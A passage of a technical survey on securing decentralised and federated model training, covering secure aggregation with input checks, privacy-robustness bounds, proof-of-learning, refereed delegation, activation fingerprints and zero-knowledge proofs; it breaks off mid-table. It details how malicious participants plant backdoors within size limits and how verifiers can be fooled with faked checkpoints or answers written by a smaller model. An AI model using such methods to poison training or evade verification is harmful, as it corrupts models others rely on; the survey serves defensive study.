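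without revealing any number on the left. If the update were too long, the four squares would have to add up to a negative number, which is impossible. The real protocol works modulo a large prime, where a negative number can look like a positive one, so the client also has to prove that its numbers are too small to wrap round.

A proof about the update doesn't protect the sum if the client can cheat with its masks. A client with an acceptable update could add 30 to one of its masks, and the sum would then be wrong by 30. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) notes that the original masking protocol guaranteed privacy but not a correct sum when clients are malicious. Proving that every client generated its masks honestly would take too much computation, so in RoFL the server checks that the masks add up to the total it is about to remove.

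### From EIFFeL to Armadillo

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the clients check one another's updates. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares and sends them to the other clients, which check them together. The server can correct false reports from a minority of clients. EIFFeL is the most flexible of these systems because it accepts any public rule that judges one update at a time, not just a size limit. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, it trained a model that recognised handwritten digits as accurately as one trained without an attack, and each training step took 2.4 seconds.

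EIFFeL's weakness is the amount of data each client must send. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) puts this at 94 MB for 100 clients and an update of 10,000 numbers, which would take 31 KB without protection, and extrapolates to 240 GB for 1,000 clients and 262,000 numbers. RoFL would need 51 MB in that larger case because each client sends a separate commitment for every entry. ACORN uses one short commitment for the whole update, and its simpler version, ACORN-detect, sends about 1 MB.

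The systems also differ in whether they can finish a round after a client cheats. If the server can detect cheating but not remove the cheater's contribution, it has to abandon the round, so one malicious client can stop the training by cheating every time. ACORN-robust avoids this by having pairs of clients commit to the mask they share. If the two commitments differ, the server can detect that one of the pair has cheated. Finding and removing all the cheaters takes several more exchanges, and the number of exchanges grows with the number of clients.

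Armadillo reduces this to three rounds, regardless of the number of clients. As in OPA, each client hides its update with a short key and splits that key among a committee, so that the server learns only the sum of the keys. Armadillo's committee consists of about 500 other clients. A committee member who receives a bad share complains to the server and proves what it received, so a malicious member cannot get an honest client excluded with a false complaint.

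The table gives the traffic for an update of 10,000 numbers. The figures for the first four protocols come from Bell and colleagues' comparison, which used 100 clients, and the last follows from the message sizes that Ma and colleagues report.

| Protocol | Who checks the proofs | If a client cheats | Rounds | Each client sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | The other clients | The server removes its update | 4 | 94 MB |
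| RoFL | The server | The round may fail | 6 | over 2 MB |
| ACORN-detect | The server | The round fails | 7 | 47 KB |
| ACORN-robust | The server, with help from paired clients | The server removes its update | 9 to 13 | 365 KB |
| Armadillo | The server, with help from a committee | The server removes its update | 3 | about 460 KB |

An Armadillo client does about 1.6 times as much computing as an ACORN-robust client, but the whole process is faster because most of the time is spent waiting. If a protocol can tolerate losing 10% of its clients in total, it can lose about 3% per round over three rounds but less than 1% per round over eleven, so with more rounds the server has to wait longer for stragglers in each one. Ma and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients and found that Armadillo took between 37 and 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust. They estimated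 how much computing ACORN-robust needs because its developers had not implemented it. The difference in waiting time is large enough that a modest error in those estimates would not change which protocol is faster.

Armadillo is meant for small models, and Ma and colleagues say that large language models are out of scope. A client needs about 15 seconds of computing for an update of 16,000 numbers. At the same rate, a million numbers would take about 15 minutes, and one update for Covenant-72B's 72 billion weights would take more than two years. Each additional number also adds 32 bytes to a client's message, compared with roughly 4 bytes in ACORN-robust.

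Armadillo and ACORN-robust protect privacy only against a server that follows the protocol. A malicious server could pair an honest client's encrypted share with the wrong commitment, and the committee member's complaint would then reveal the share. RoFL and ACORN-detect claim to withstand malicious servers, but according to Ma and colleagues, neither has a formal proof that covers input validation. The usual proof technique requires changing some of the clients' random values afterwards, but input validation makes clients commit to those values. A protocol with such a proof may still be possible, but adding a check on the clients can weaken the privacy guarantees that anyone can prove.

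### Harmful updates of ordinary size

A size limit stops a client from outweighing the others with a very large update, but the client can still send a harmful update that is no larger than anyone else's.

Lycklama and colleagues tested the effect of limiting the size of updates on models that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. About 30 or 40 clients took part in each round, and one of them was malicious. Without a limit, that client could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits or 100 for the photographs. A suitable limit stopped this attack completely.

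They then let the attacker take part in every round, with the limit in place. When the attacker tried to change how the model classified common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, it succeeded less than 10% of the time, because training on the honest clients' data kept correcting the model. Attacks on rare inputs succeeded more often. The attacker taught the model to read European sevens, which have a bar through them, as ones, and this worked half the time after 75 rounds. Teaching the other model to classify planes in one airline's colours as trucks took about 500 rounds to work as often. Few honest clients had such images, so few of their updates corrected these errors.

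An attacker can make its own rare inputs by adding a small pattern of pixels to common images. Lycklama and colleagues found that this made the attack on digits succeed where it had failed. The attacker can also follow the training procedure honestly and falsify only its data, which worked nearly as well in some of the tests. A proof that the client computed its update correctly would not detect the false data.

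They think the problem is inherent in learning. A model that can learn about a rare disease from the one hospital that treats it can also learn a falsehood about a rare input from one malicious client. The same ability to memorise unusual examples makes membership inference possible, so noise added for differential privacy may help against both attacks, though it reduces accuracy.

Lycklama and colleagues still regard size limits as a valuable defence, since an attacker on a phone network would rarely be selected often enough to keep up a slow attack. They estimate that the attacker would need to control more than 1% of all the phones, which could be hundreds of thousands of devices. This argument is reasonable for Google's keyboard but weak for ten hospitals that all take part in every round. It is weaker still for an open training run, where participants decide how often to contribute.

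A limit that is too loose also lets attackers send large harmful updates, while one that is too tight forces honest clients to shrink their updates, which slows training. Honest updates get smaller as training progresses, so a limit that was right at the start becomes too loose. Lycklama and colleagues ask clients to report the size of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median reported size. Lying about size has little effect as long as most clients are honest, and the sizes reveal very little about anyone's data.

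Other systems try to check more than an update's size. In ByzSFL, each client calculates its own FLTrust weight and proves in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. Fan and colleagues report that this is about 100 times faster than earlier ways of combining such rules with encrypted updates. But ByzSFL relies on two servers that do not collude, and the server needs its own trustworthy dataset, which federated projects often lack. An attacker can also disguise a harmful update by adding it to the server's own update. If the harmful part is half as long as the server's update and at right angles to it, the combined update still has a similarity score of 0.89 out of 1 with the server's, so the harmful part would be included at almost full weight.

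### The price of privacy and robustness together

Clients can also hide their updates with noise instead of masks. The server then sees a noisy version of each update and can still apply a median or a similar rule. The noise also makes honest clients harder to tell from malicious ones, so the usefulness of this approach depends on how much accuracy it loses.

*Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) led to the conjecture that combining the two properties was impractical because batches would have to grow with the size of the model. In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023), Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues attribute that conclusion to an unnecessarily strict definition of robustness and prove how much error is unavoidable.

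Take *n* workers, of whom up to *f* are malicious. Each has *m* records, and the model has *d* parameters. *G* measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ because their data differ. The error is the gap between the loss the trained model reaches on the honest workers' data and the lowest loss it could have reached. For any method that gives each worker's records (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the error in the worst case is at least of the order of

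$$\frac{d}{n m^2 \varepsilon^2} + \frac{f}{n m^2 \varepsilon^2} + \frac{f G^2}{n}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms.

The expression d/(nm²ε²) is the error that privacy alone adds. One record among *m* can shift a worker's average by about 1/*m*, so hiding that record requires noise with a variance of about 1/(ε²m²) in each of the *d* parameters. Averaging over *n* workers divides that variance by *n*.

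Robustness alone adds an error of fG²/n. If one hospital treats unusual patients, the server may be unable to tell its honest update from an attack, and will then make errors whether it keeps or drops such updates. Collecting more records at each hospital does not reduce this error, because the hospitals' patients would still differ.

The remaining term, f/(nm²ε²), is the extra error from requiring privacy and robustness at the same time. It arises because a robust rule may have to rely heavily on one worker's update, which leaves less averaging to reduce the noise. For example, if three workers send −1, 1 and some number *x* between them, the average includes only a third of the noise in *x*, while the median is *x* itself and includes all of it. The proof uses a similar arrangement, in which all but one of the workers hold only −1s or 1s.

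This extra error is tiny for large models. It is *f*/*d* times the error from privacy alone, whatever the values of *n*, *m* and ε. With a million parameters and ten malicious workers, that is a hundred-thousandth. Anyone who can accept the error from the privacy noise can therefore accept the extra error from robustness too, provided that the honest workers' data are reasonably similar.

This result depends on the rule the server uses to combine updates. With a coordinate-wise median, the best known guarantee on the extra error is worse by a factor of *d*, which makes the extra error *f* times the error from privacy alone instead of a negligible fraction of it. This is because noise in a million parameters puts honest updates far apart overall, even though they differ little in any one direction. Allouah and colleagues therefore propose a rule that examines every possible group of *n* −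 *f* updates, finds the group that spreads least in its widest direction, and averages it. They prove that this matches the lower limit up to a logarithmic factor. However, the rule is impractical, since 100 workers and ten attackers already give about 17 trillion groups to examine.

The theorem assumes that fewer than half the workers are malicious, that the server is honest but curious, and that the workers do not communicate with one another. The lower limit comes from estimating an average, and the matching method is for convex problems, which do not include training neural networks. The full statement also requires a very small epsilon, below about 0.007 for 100 workers with 1,000 records each. Allouah and colleagues say that a different proof would remove this condition but weaken the limit slightly. The proof of the extra error only needs an epsilon below 1. The formula omits constants,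 so it shows how the error grows but not how large it will be in a particular project.

The most important assumption is that the server is curious. Allouah and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on trusted servers, where privacy and robustness reinforce each other. A trusted server can compare the exact updates before adding noise to the result. If the aggregation rule is robust, no single contribution can change the result much, so a little noise is enough to hide any one contribution. And if the result is private, a few false records cannot change it much. Privacy and robustness conflict when the workers have to add noise before anyone has looked for attackers.

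### Shared randomness in place of a trusted server

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) takes a middle ground between trusting the server completely and not trusting it at all. It assumes only that each pair of workers shares a secret random seed. The 2023 theorem does not cover this case, because its workers share no secrets.

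In CAFCOR, each worker adds noise that cancels in pairs, as the masks in secure aggregation do, plus some independent noise. A mask hides an update completely, but this noise is only as large as differential privacy requires, so the server can still look for outliers. Each update is about as noisy as it would be if the worker trusted nobody, but most of the noise cancels in the average.

The server then finds the direction in which the updates spread most and reduces the weight of those farthest out. It repeats this at most 2*f* times and keeps the average with the smallest spread. This takes a practical amount of computing and gives much the same guarantee as examining all 17 trillion groups.

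CAFCOR protects a worker's entire dataset, so the number of records does not appear in its error. The main part of the error is of the order of

$$\frac{(f+1)\,d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

compared with d/(n²ε²) for a trusted server and d/(nε²) for fully local noise. With 100 workers and five attackers, the three are in the ratio 6 to 1 to 100. The factor *f* + 1 appears because malicious workers can tell the server their seeds, which lets it strip out the noise they share with honest workers. The honest workers then need enough other noise to stay protected.

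Allouah and colleagues tested this with 100 workers on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. With five attackers, accuracy was 83% on digits and 72% on clothing, the same as with a trusted server and no attackers. If the attackers also gave the server their seeds, accuracy on digits fell by 8 percentage points. With fully local noise, accuracy was at most about 30%.

These tests are better evidence of robustness than of privacy, because epsilon was between 26 and 40. At 26.4, including a worker's data could multiply the probability of some result by almost 300 billion, so the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. Protecting a worker's whole dataset is hard, and 100 workers are too few to do it with a small epsilon and a usable model. The formula suggests that many more workers would help, as long as the number of attackers doesn't grow with them. If the malicious share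 stays at a tenth, the error shrinks no faster as workers are added than it does with local noise, although it stays about ten times smaller.

CAFCOR also needs an upper limit on the number of attackers in advance, but nobody knows how many attackers an open run will have. An operator with 40 of the 100 identities would raise the factor from 6 to 41, which removes most of the advantage over local noise. An operator with more than half could outvote the honest workers under any of these rules.

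## Checking work by repeating it, and what the checker has to see

A checker can test a participant's work by repeating it. Running the same steps on the same data, from the same starting weights, should give the same result. Unlike robust averaging, this check doesn't depend on what other participants sent, but the checker needs the data and the weights, or at least part of them.

Repeating everything would double the cost of training, so checkers usually take samples. If a checker repeats a random 5% of steps, a worker who fakes one step escapes 95% of the time. The chance of catching a worker who fakes *k* steps is

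$$1 - 0.95^{k}$$

which is 64% for 20 steps and 99% for 90. The worker has to commit to all its results before the checker picks the sample. Otherwise it could do only the chosen steps honestly.

Sampling works best against workers who cheat to save effort. At a 5% checking rate, a fine worth more than 20 steps' pay makes faking a step unprofitable on average, as long as the worker cannot avoid the fine by returning under a new name. Sampling offers much less protection against a saboteur, who may need only one oversized update to plant a backdoor.

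### Checkpoints and spot checks

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that whoever trains a model should keep a record that others can spot-check. The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps, along with the settings, signatures of the training data and a list of the examples used at each step. A verifier loads one saved checkpoint W<sub>t</sub>, repeats the next *k* steps, and compares the result W′ with the next checkpoint in the record. Two machines rarely produce exactly the same numbers, so the verifier accepts the segment if

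$$d\left(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}\right) < \delta$$

where *d* is a measure of distance and δ is a tolerance. An organiser can use this to check a hired worker, and a developer can use it to show that it trained a model that somebody else claims. To save effort, the verifier may check only the largest few updates from each pass through the data, on the theory that a faked record contains sudden jumps.

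The first published attack appeared within months, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The attacker fabricates training data that produces almost no update. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that this attack worked only if the attacker could choose *k*, which the verifier chooses. They then found a simpler attack that always works against a fixed tolerance.

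Suppose a thief has stolen a model in which one weight is 10, and the tolerance is 0.1. The thief invents a starting value of 0 and a series of checkpoints, each 0.05 higher than the last, and declares a learning rate close to zero. The verifier loads the checkpoint at 5.00 and repeats the training, which barely moves the weight. The next checkpoint is 5.05, which is within the tolerance of the verifier's result. Checking every segment doesn't help, because every segment passes. Each faked update also takes less computation than one forward pass.

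Another of their attacks exploits the rule that the verifier checks the largest updates. If it checks the five largest from each pass through the data, the attacker makes five real updates with a very high learning rate and invents the rest. Checking a random sample would have been safer against this attack.

The near-zero learning rate works because the thief chooses the settings. An organiser who hires workers normally fixes the learning rate and the data in advance, so the verifier's rerun would change the weights much more than the faked record does. A hired worker could still shift each segment by slightly less than the tolerance δ in any direction. A smaller δ would leave less room for this but would also reject more honest work.

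Fang and colleagues found no practical way to build a fully valid record for a stolen model with less computation than training takes. Nobody has proved that this is impossible, and they argue that a proof would need a better theory of how neural networks train.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) aims only to make cheating unprofitable. In its tests, a verifier checked 50 of 1,000 passes through the data in 6.1% of the training time. Sending the weights was a heavier burden than the computation, because the verifier needs a full copy of them for every segment it checks. It also needs the exact examples used in that segment, so a hospital training on patient records would have to show them to the verifier.

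### Why honest machines disagree

The tolerance is necessary because computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips divide long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips divide them differently. The resulting rounding differences are tiny at first but can grow over many layers and steps.

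One remedy is to make every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library, RepOps, that does this. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps computes the entries of the result in parallel but adds up the terms of each entry one after another. The researchers, most of whom work at the decentralised computing company Gensyn, found that training a one-billion-parameter Llama model with RepOps took 67% longer on an A100 data-centre chip and 374% longer on the older T4. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model took 126% longer.

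These figures understate the overhead for most large runs. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and was compared with ordinary 32-bit software, but large models usually train in 16 bits, which is much faster. RepOps also works on only one chip at a time, so it could not have checked the work of Covenant-72B's participants, who used at least eight chips each.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed another remedy in 2024. Each machine calculates with extra digits and then rounds to the normal precision, which usually removes the differences. When a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that two machines might round it differently, the worker records which way it rounded, and the checker rounds the same way. Arun and colleagues put the overhead at 20% to 40% for GPT-2, plus 18 MB of rounding records per training step, or 1.8 TB for a run of 100,000 steps. They object that nothing guarantees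 the errors will stay within the extra digits.

### Two workers and a referee

With exact reproducibility, a checker no longer needs to repeat a whole segment. In refereed delegation, the client gives the same job to two workers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power finds which is wrong. The method guarantees the right result if at least one worker is honest.

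Suppose the job has 8,000 training steps. Each worker sends the referee 20 hashes, one for its checkpoint after every 400 steps. If the hashes match at step 2,400 but differ at step 2,800, both workers repeat those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20. They then repeat the 20 steps in which the first difference appears and send a hash for each one. Each worker has repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the job, and the referee knows the first step where their results differ.

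Next, the workers break that step down into operations, such as matrix multiplications, and send hashes of the inputs and outputs of each. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. If the workers disagree about which operation the model's design specifies, the referee checks the design. If they disagree about the inputs, the referee can tell from the earlier hashes which worker changed them. The referee has to run the operation only if the workers agree on the inputs but not on the output. This takes about a hundredth as much computing power as running the model, and the inputs take up dozens of megabytes.

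The referee therefore sees very little during a dispute beyond the starting weights and the training data. Arun and colleagues give it both, though hashes would probably be enough for everything except the disputed operation. But each worker needs all the weights and data because it does the whole job. This doesn't matter when both are public, but in a federated project, a hospital would have to give its records to another worker to have its update checked.

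Using two workers and RepOps takes about 3.3 times as much GPU time as ordinary 32-bit training on an A100. The guarantee fails if one attacker controls both workers, because both can return the same false result. If an attacker has 10% of the machines and the client picks two at random, the attacker controls both about 1% of the time. A Sybil attacker can raise that 10% share by adding fake identities.

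### Fingerprints of activations

When a host serves a finished model, the user may want to know that the host is running the promised model and not a smaller one, a lower-precision version, or the right model with hidden instructions added to the prompt. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) check this in *TOPLOC* with a short fingerprint of the model's activations. Most of them work at Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2.

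For every 32 tokens, the host finds the 128 largest final-layer activations for one token, since rounding disturbs large values least. It encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial. This fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, while storing the activations for all 32 tokens would take 262 KB for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The checker runs the promised model on the prompt and answer together, which is much faster than generating the answer token by token, and compares its own largest activations with the fingerprint.

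The comparison allows for rounding. A computer stores each number as a multiplier times two raised to an exponent. Ong and colleagues accept a fingerprint if at most 38 of its 128 exponents differ and the multipliers are close.

| What the host ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The promised model, on different chips or with different software | At most 28 |
| The promised model with hidden instructions in the prompt | At least 67 |
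| A different model | At least 125 |

The method made no errors in these tests, but the hosts were not trying to evade it. A dishonest host could write the answer with a small model, then run the large model over the finished text once to produce the fingerprint. The activations would be correct for that text, although the large model might never have written it. A checker could narrow this gap by also testing whether each token was a likely choice, since its rerun gives the large model's probabilities anyway. Ong and colleagues acknowledge the gap, and also report that 8-bit rounding is hard to tell from 16-bit and that slight fine-tuning or small changes to the prompt may go unnoticed.

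The checker needs the full weights, the prompt and the answer. A user who could run the whole model would need a host less, so the practical checker is someone who samples answers on behalf of many users and reads their prompts. Publishing the fingerprints isn't safe either, because anyone with the weights can guess a prompt and answer, compute their fingerprint and see whether it matches.

### Scoring an update by its effect

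Covenant-72B's validator checked participants' updates without repeating any training. According to Lidin and colleagues, it measured the model's loss on a small batch of text before and after applying one participant's update. A useful update lowers the loss. The validator scored only some participants in each round and kept a running ranking, because a score from one small batch is noisy. It also scaled each update relative to the median length, so that nobody could dominate the average with a very large one.

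The system assigned each participant certain text to train on, which helped the validator detect copying, because an update should lower the loss most on the text it came from. Suppose the loss starts at 2.500 on both the participant's assigned text and random text. An honest update might lower it to 2.497 on the assigned text and 2.499 on the random text. An update copied from another participant might lower it to 2.499 on the assigned text and 2.498 on the random text, and the participant who copied it then gets a negative score.

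This check takes little computation. Each participant trained on 5,760 sequences per round. If the validator tested an update on 20 assigned and 20 random sequences, before and after applying it, the validator would do about 0.5% as much computing as the participant did. Rounding differences hardly matter, since the check doesn't require numbers to match exactly.

But a good score shows only that an update is useful, not that the participant followed the rules. A participant could add a backdoor to a useful update and still score well. The validator also has to hold the current weights, each participant's unmasked update and some of the text used to compute it, which a hospital would be unwilling to supply.

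The table summarises what these methods require the checker to hold.

| Method | Weights | Data | Other information | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Full checkpoints | The examples in each checked segment | The training settings | Changes smaller than the tolerance |
| Refereed delegation | Starting weights for the referee, everything for the second worker | All of it | Hashes, and the inputs to one operation | Two workers who collude |
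| Activation fingerprints | All | The prompt and the answer | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Text that a smaller model wrote |
| Contribution scoring | All | Some assigned and some random text | Each participant's update | Backdoors |

Because Covenant-72B's weights and text were public, anyone with enough computing power could have repeated the validator's scoring. The more a project hides, the fewer people can check it, and the project must trust those people with what it hides.

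### How Agora checks its workers

Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, withheld the full weights from contributors, so contributors could not check one another's work as Covenant's participants could. Avraham and colleagues describe several services that partly replace such checks.

The Authorizer controls which machines may join. It tests a new machine's memory and connection speed, and checks that other machines can reach it and that it runs an unmodified copy of the software. It then issues a signed credential that expires quickly, so the operator can expel a machine by not renewing its credential. The machine's owner can still change the software after the check unless an enclave prevents it.

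A Health Monitor reads the shared directory in which machines announce themselves. It checks that each machine is authorised and working on its assigned stage, and that every stage has enough machines. It accepts training loss reports only from authorised trainer processes. A Metrics Monitor collects figures such as processor use, batches completed and gradient size, but each machine reports its own. Workers are supposed to shut themselves down if they produce invalid gradients or keep failing to average their weights, but a malicious owner could remove that rule.

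These services detect broken or absent machines much better than dishonest ones. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator has no direct way to check a contributor's machine and "confirm that it is doing the work it was admitted to do". A faulty result could enter the model through the activations a machine passed on or the weights it sent for averaging. Outsiders ran about 12 of the 16 machines in each middle stage. The averaging software gave each machine's weights influence in proportion to the number of examples the machine reported processing, so a dishonest machine could increase its influence by exaggerating that number. The trainer processes know how many examples they sent to each machine, so the operator could check the reported number.

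Pluralis could also have repeated some of the work, since it had every stage. It would have needed the exact weights of the machine it was checking, because the weights of machines on the same stage diverge between averages. One middle stage was about 3.6 GB, which takes two and a half minutes to send at 200 megabits per second. Spot checks were therefore practical, and the operator would have learned almost nothing new about the model from them. They would be harder in the fully decentralised system that Pluralis wants to build, where no operator holds every stage.

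### Checking one stage at a time

In such a system, another machine on the same stage could do the rechecking. It already has nearly the same weights, so it would learn little about the model. It would also need the activations that entered the stage for the examples being checked, and a curious checker could try to turn these back into text. The organiser could instead appoint a small group of trusted checkers and give each only one stage. Together they could assemble the whole model, so this protects the weights only if they don't collude.

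*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, all at Pluralis Research, 2026) proposes verifiers that need no weights. They sit between the stages and receive every activation on the forward pass and every activation gradient on the backward pass. Each verifier keeps a running average of what a stage normally produces and measures how far each new result is from that average. On the backward pass, it replaces suspicious gradients with the average gradient so that training can continue. Workers are banned after five violations, or immediately after an extreme one.

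This adds very little overhead because nobody repeats any work, but it tests only whether a result looks normal. Dolatabadi and colleagues assume that the verifiers and the first and last stages are honest, and that fewer than half the machines on any other stage are malicious. Training also has to begin with a period in which all the workers are honest. Pluralis-8B would have met that condition, since only the operator's own machines took part in its first 5,000 steps.

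The test used a 600-million-parameter Llama model with 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. Without verification, workers who sent only zeros as activations raised the final loss from 3.82 to 11.76. With verification, the verifiers caught all of these workers, usually within seven steps, and the final loss was 3.81. The verifiers also caught attackers who knew about the running average and tried to shift it gradually.

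The verifiers caught none of the workers who reversed their gradients or randomly flipped some of the signs. Gradient signs vary a lot from one example to the next, which probably explains why the altered ones looked normal. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too subtle to detect do little harm, and they prove an upper limit on the harm that is proportional to the detection threshold. The worst of these attacks raised the loss to 3.99, which corresponds to about 19% higher perplexity. A developer would notice that, though it is far better than a ruined run. On a model with four billion parameters, the verifiers caught 69% of the malicious workers, and the loss ended 0.05 above normal. All these attackers were trying to disrupt training, so the results are weak evidence about a worker who wants to plant a backdoor while keeping its activations close to normal.

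An honest majority on every stage is also hard to guarantee. If 80 machines are randomly divided into five stages of 16, Dolatabadi and colleagues' formula guarantees such majorities with 99% probability only if at most 4 machines are malicious. The formula is cautious, but by direct calculation, 20 malicious machines would still make up at least half of the machines in at least one stage about 7% of the time.

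The verifiers' access creates privacy risks. A dishonest verifier could recover text from the activations, or train a copy of each stage from its inputs and outputs. In Pluralis-8B, the trainer processes would have been a natural place for verifiers because they already carried this traffic. Pluralis-13B has no equivalent place because its activations bypass the trainers.

Running averages also conflict with the coordinate changes that Long and colleagues proposed to keep stages collected at different times from fitting together. After a change, the old average no longer describes normal activations, so an honest worker would look like an attacker. Verifiers could convert their averages if machines sent them each transform, but they would then have everything needed to join those stages.

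## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and inference

A worker could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it computed its stage correctly without revealing its weights or activations to a verifier. A proof of inference usually shows that the prover knows weights matching a published commitment, and that the model with those weights gives a particular answer to a particular prompt. A proof of training shows that the agreed training steps, applied to a committed dataset and committed initial weights, produce weights that match a third commitment.

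A zero-knowledge proof hides private values from the verifier but not from the prover, the party that does the computation and makes the proof. A stranger's machine can prove that it ran the right model, but its owner can still read the weights and the prompt. In a pipeline, each host could prove only its own stage and commit to the activations it received and sent. Neighbouring hosts would then compare commitments, and no checker would have to see the activations.

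### From weights to equations

The prover first commits to the weights so that it cannot change them later. Pedersen commitments, a common type based on elliptic curves, keep the weights secret without relying on any unproven assumption. Someone who broke elliptic-curve cryptography could forge proofs but could not recover weights from old commitments.

Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, while models use fractions, so the prover multiplies every number by a scale and rounds. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.5 becomes 50 and an activation of −1.24 becomes −124. Their product, −6,200, has a scale of 10,000, so the prover divides it by 100 to get −62, which represents −0.62. Each multiplication, addition and rounding becomes an equation that the hidden numbers must satisfy.

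Exponentials and square roots don't fit such equations well, so the prover and verifier agree on a table of permitted inputs and their outputs. The prover then shows that every pair it used is in the table. Cryptographers call this a lookup argument.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check such a product with much less work than computing it. If a prover claims that *Y* = *XW*, the verifier picks a random vector *r* and tests whether

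$$Yr = X(Wr)$$

The verifier computes *Wr*, then multiplies the result by *X*, so it only multiplies matrices by vectors. For *n* × *n* matrices, the test takes about 3*n*² multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes *n*³. With *n* = 4,096, that is about 50 million instead of 69 billion.

Take

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&5\end{pmatrix},\quad Y=\begin{pmatrix}4&10\\10&20\end{pmatrix},\quad r=\begin{pmatrix}3\\7\end{pmatrix}$$

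Here *Wr* is (6, 38) and *X*(*Wr*) is (82, 170). *Yr* is also (82, 170), so the verifier accepts. If the prover had put 21 in place of the 20, *Yr* would have been (82, 177).

A wrong product rarely passes the check. If *Y* is wrong, then *Y* − *XW* has a row *d* with a nonzero entry d<sub>j</sub>. The check misses the error only if the product of *d* and *r* is zero. For any given values of the other entries of *r*, exactly one value of r<sub>j</sub> makes that product zero, so the chance of a miss is at most 1 in *p*, where *p* is the prime modulus. Many systems use primes of about 256 bits, which makes the chance negligible.

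The prover must fix *Y* before it learns *r*. If it knew that *r* was (3, 7), it could change the second row to (17, 17) by adding 7 to the first entry and subtracting 3 from the second, and the test would still produce 170.

### Hiding the numbers

In Freivalds' test, the verifier sees all three matrices. To hide them, the prover commits to them before receiving *r*, then uses random masks to prove that the equation holds for the committed matrices.

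For example, the prover can show that the second row of *W*, *w* = (1, 5), gives 38 when multiplied by *r* = (3, 7), without revealing the row. All arithmetic is modulo 101. The prover commits to a random mask *u* = (60, 18) and announces *u* · *r* = 306 ≡ 3. The verifier then sends a random number, say 10, and the prover answers with *z* = *u* + 10*w* = (70, 68). The verifier checks that *z* · *r* = 686 ≡ 80 matches 3 + 10 × 38 = 383 ≡ 80. If the prover had claimed 39 instead of 38, the second expression would have been 3 + 10 × 39 = 393 ≡ 90, which does not match 80.

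The verifier must also confirm that *z* came from the committed row. Some commitments add up in the same way as the numbers inside them, so the verifier can combine the commitments to *u* and *w* into a commitment to *z* and check *z* against it. Because *u* was random, *z* looks random too. Revealing the 38 would disclose something about the weights, so real protocols also keep such intermediate results behind commitments.

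This proof is as long as the row. Most provers for large models shorten it with the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one value. Suppose the committed numbers are 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the prover claims they add up to 10. The formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + *x* − 2*y* gives these four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up *f* over both values of *y* and sends the result, 4 + 2*x*. The verifier checks that the values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10. It then picks a random *x*, say 5, where the formula gives 14.
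2. The prover sends *f*(5, *y*) = 8 − 2*y*. The verifier checks that 8 and 6 add up to 14, then picks a random *y*, say 9, where the formula gives −10.
3. The prover uses its commitment to prove that *f*(5, 9) is −10.

A prover who claims a false total has to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula and the true one would almost certainly give different values at a random *x*. Checking the sum of four numbers takes two rounds, and checking the sum of a million takes only 20.

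In an interactive proof, the verifier has to be online to pick random numbers. In most systems, the prover instead derives them from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, so anyone can check the proof later. But a dishonest prover can then retry in private until it gets numbers that let a false proof pass, so the chance of this happening on each attempt has to be extremely small.

### What the systems prove and how long they take

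Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compare proof systems and measure six of them. The systems prove quite different statements.

The inference prover zkLLM proves one pass of a language model over a text, while DeepProve proves a whole generated answer at once. The start-up Attestable says it does this at close to normal speed. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, a version of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 converted to integers, but reports timings only for single components. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a method for proving that randomly chosen parts of the computation behind an answer were correct.

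Kaizen (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) and ZkAudit (2024) prove individual training steps, including the backward pass. VeriLoRA proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) proves the score of a finished model.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
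| zkLLM (2024) | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 s | under 200 KB | 2.4 s (7-billion model) |
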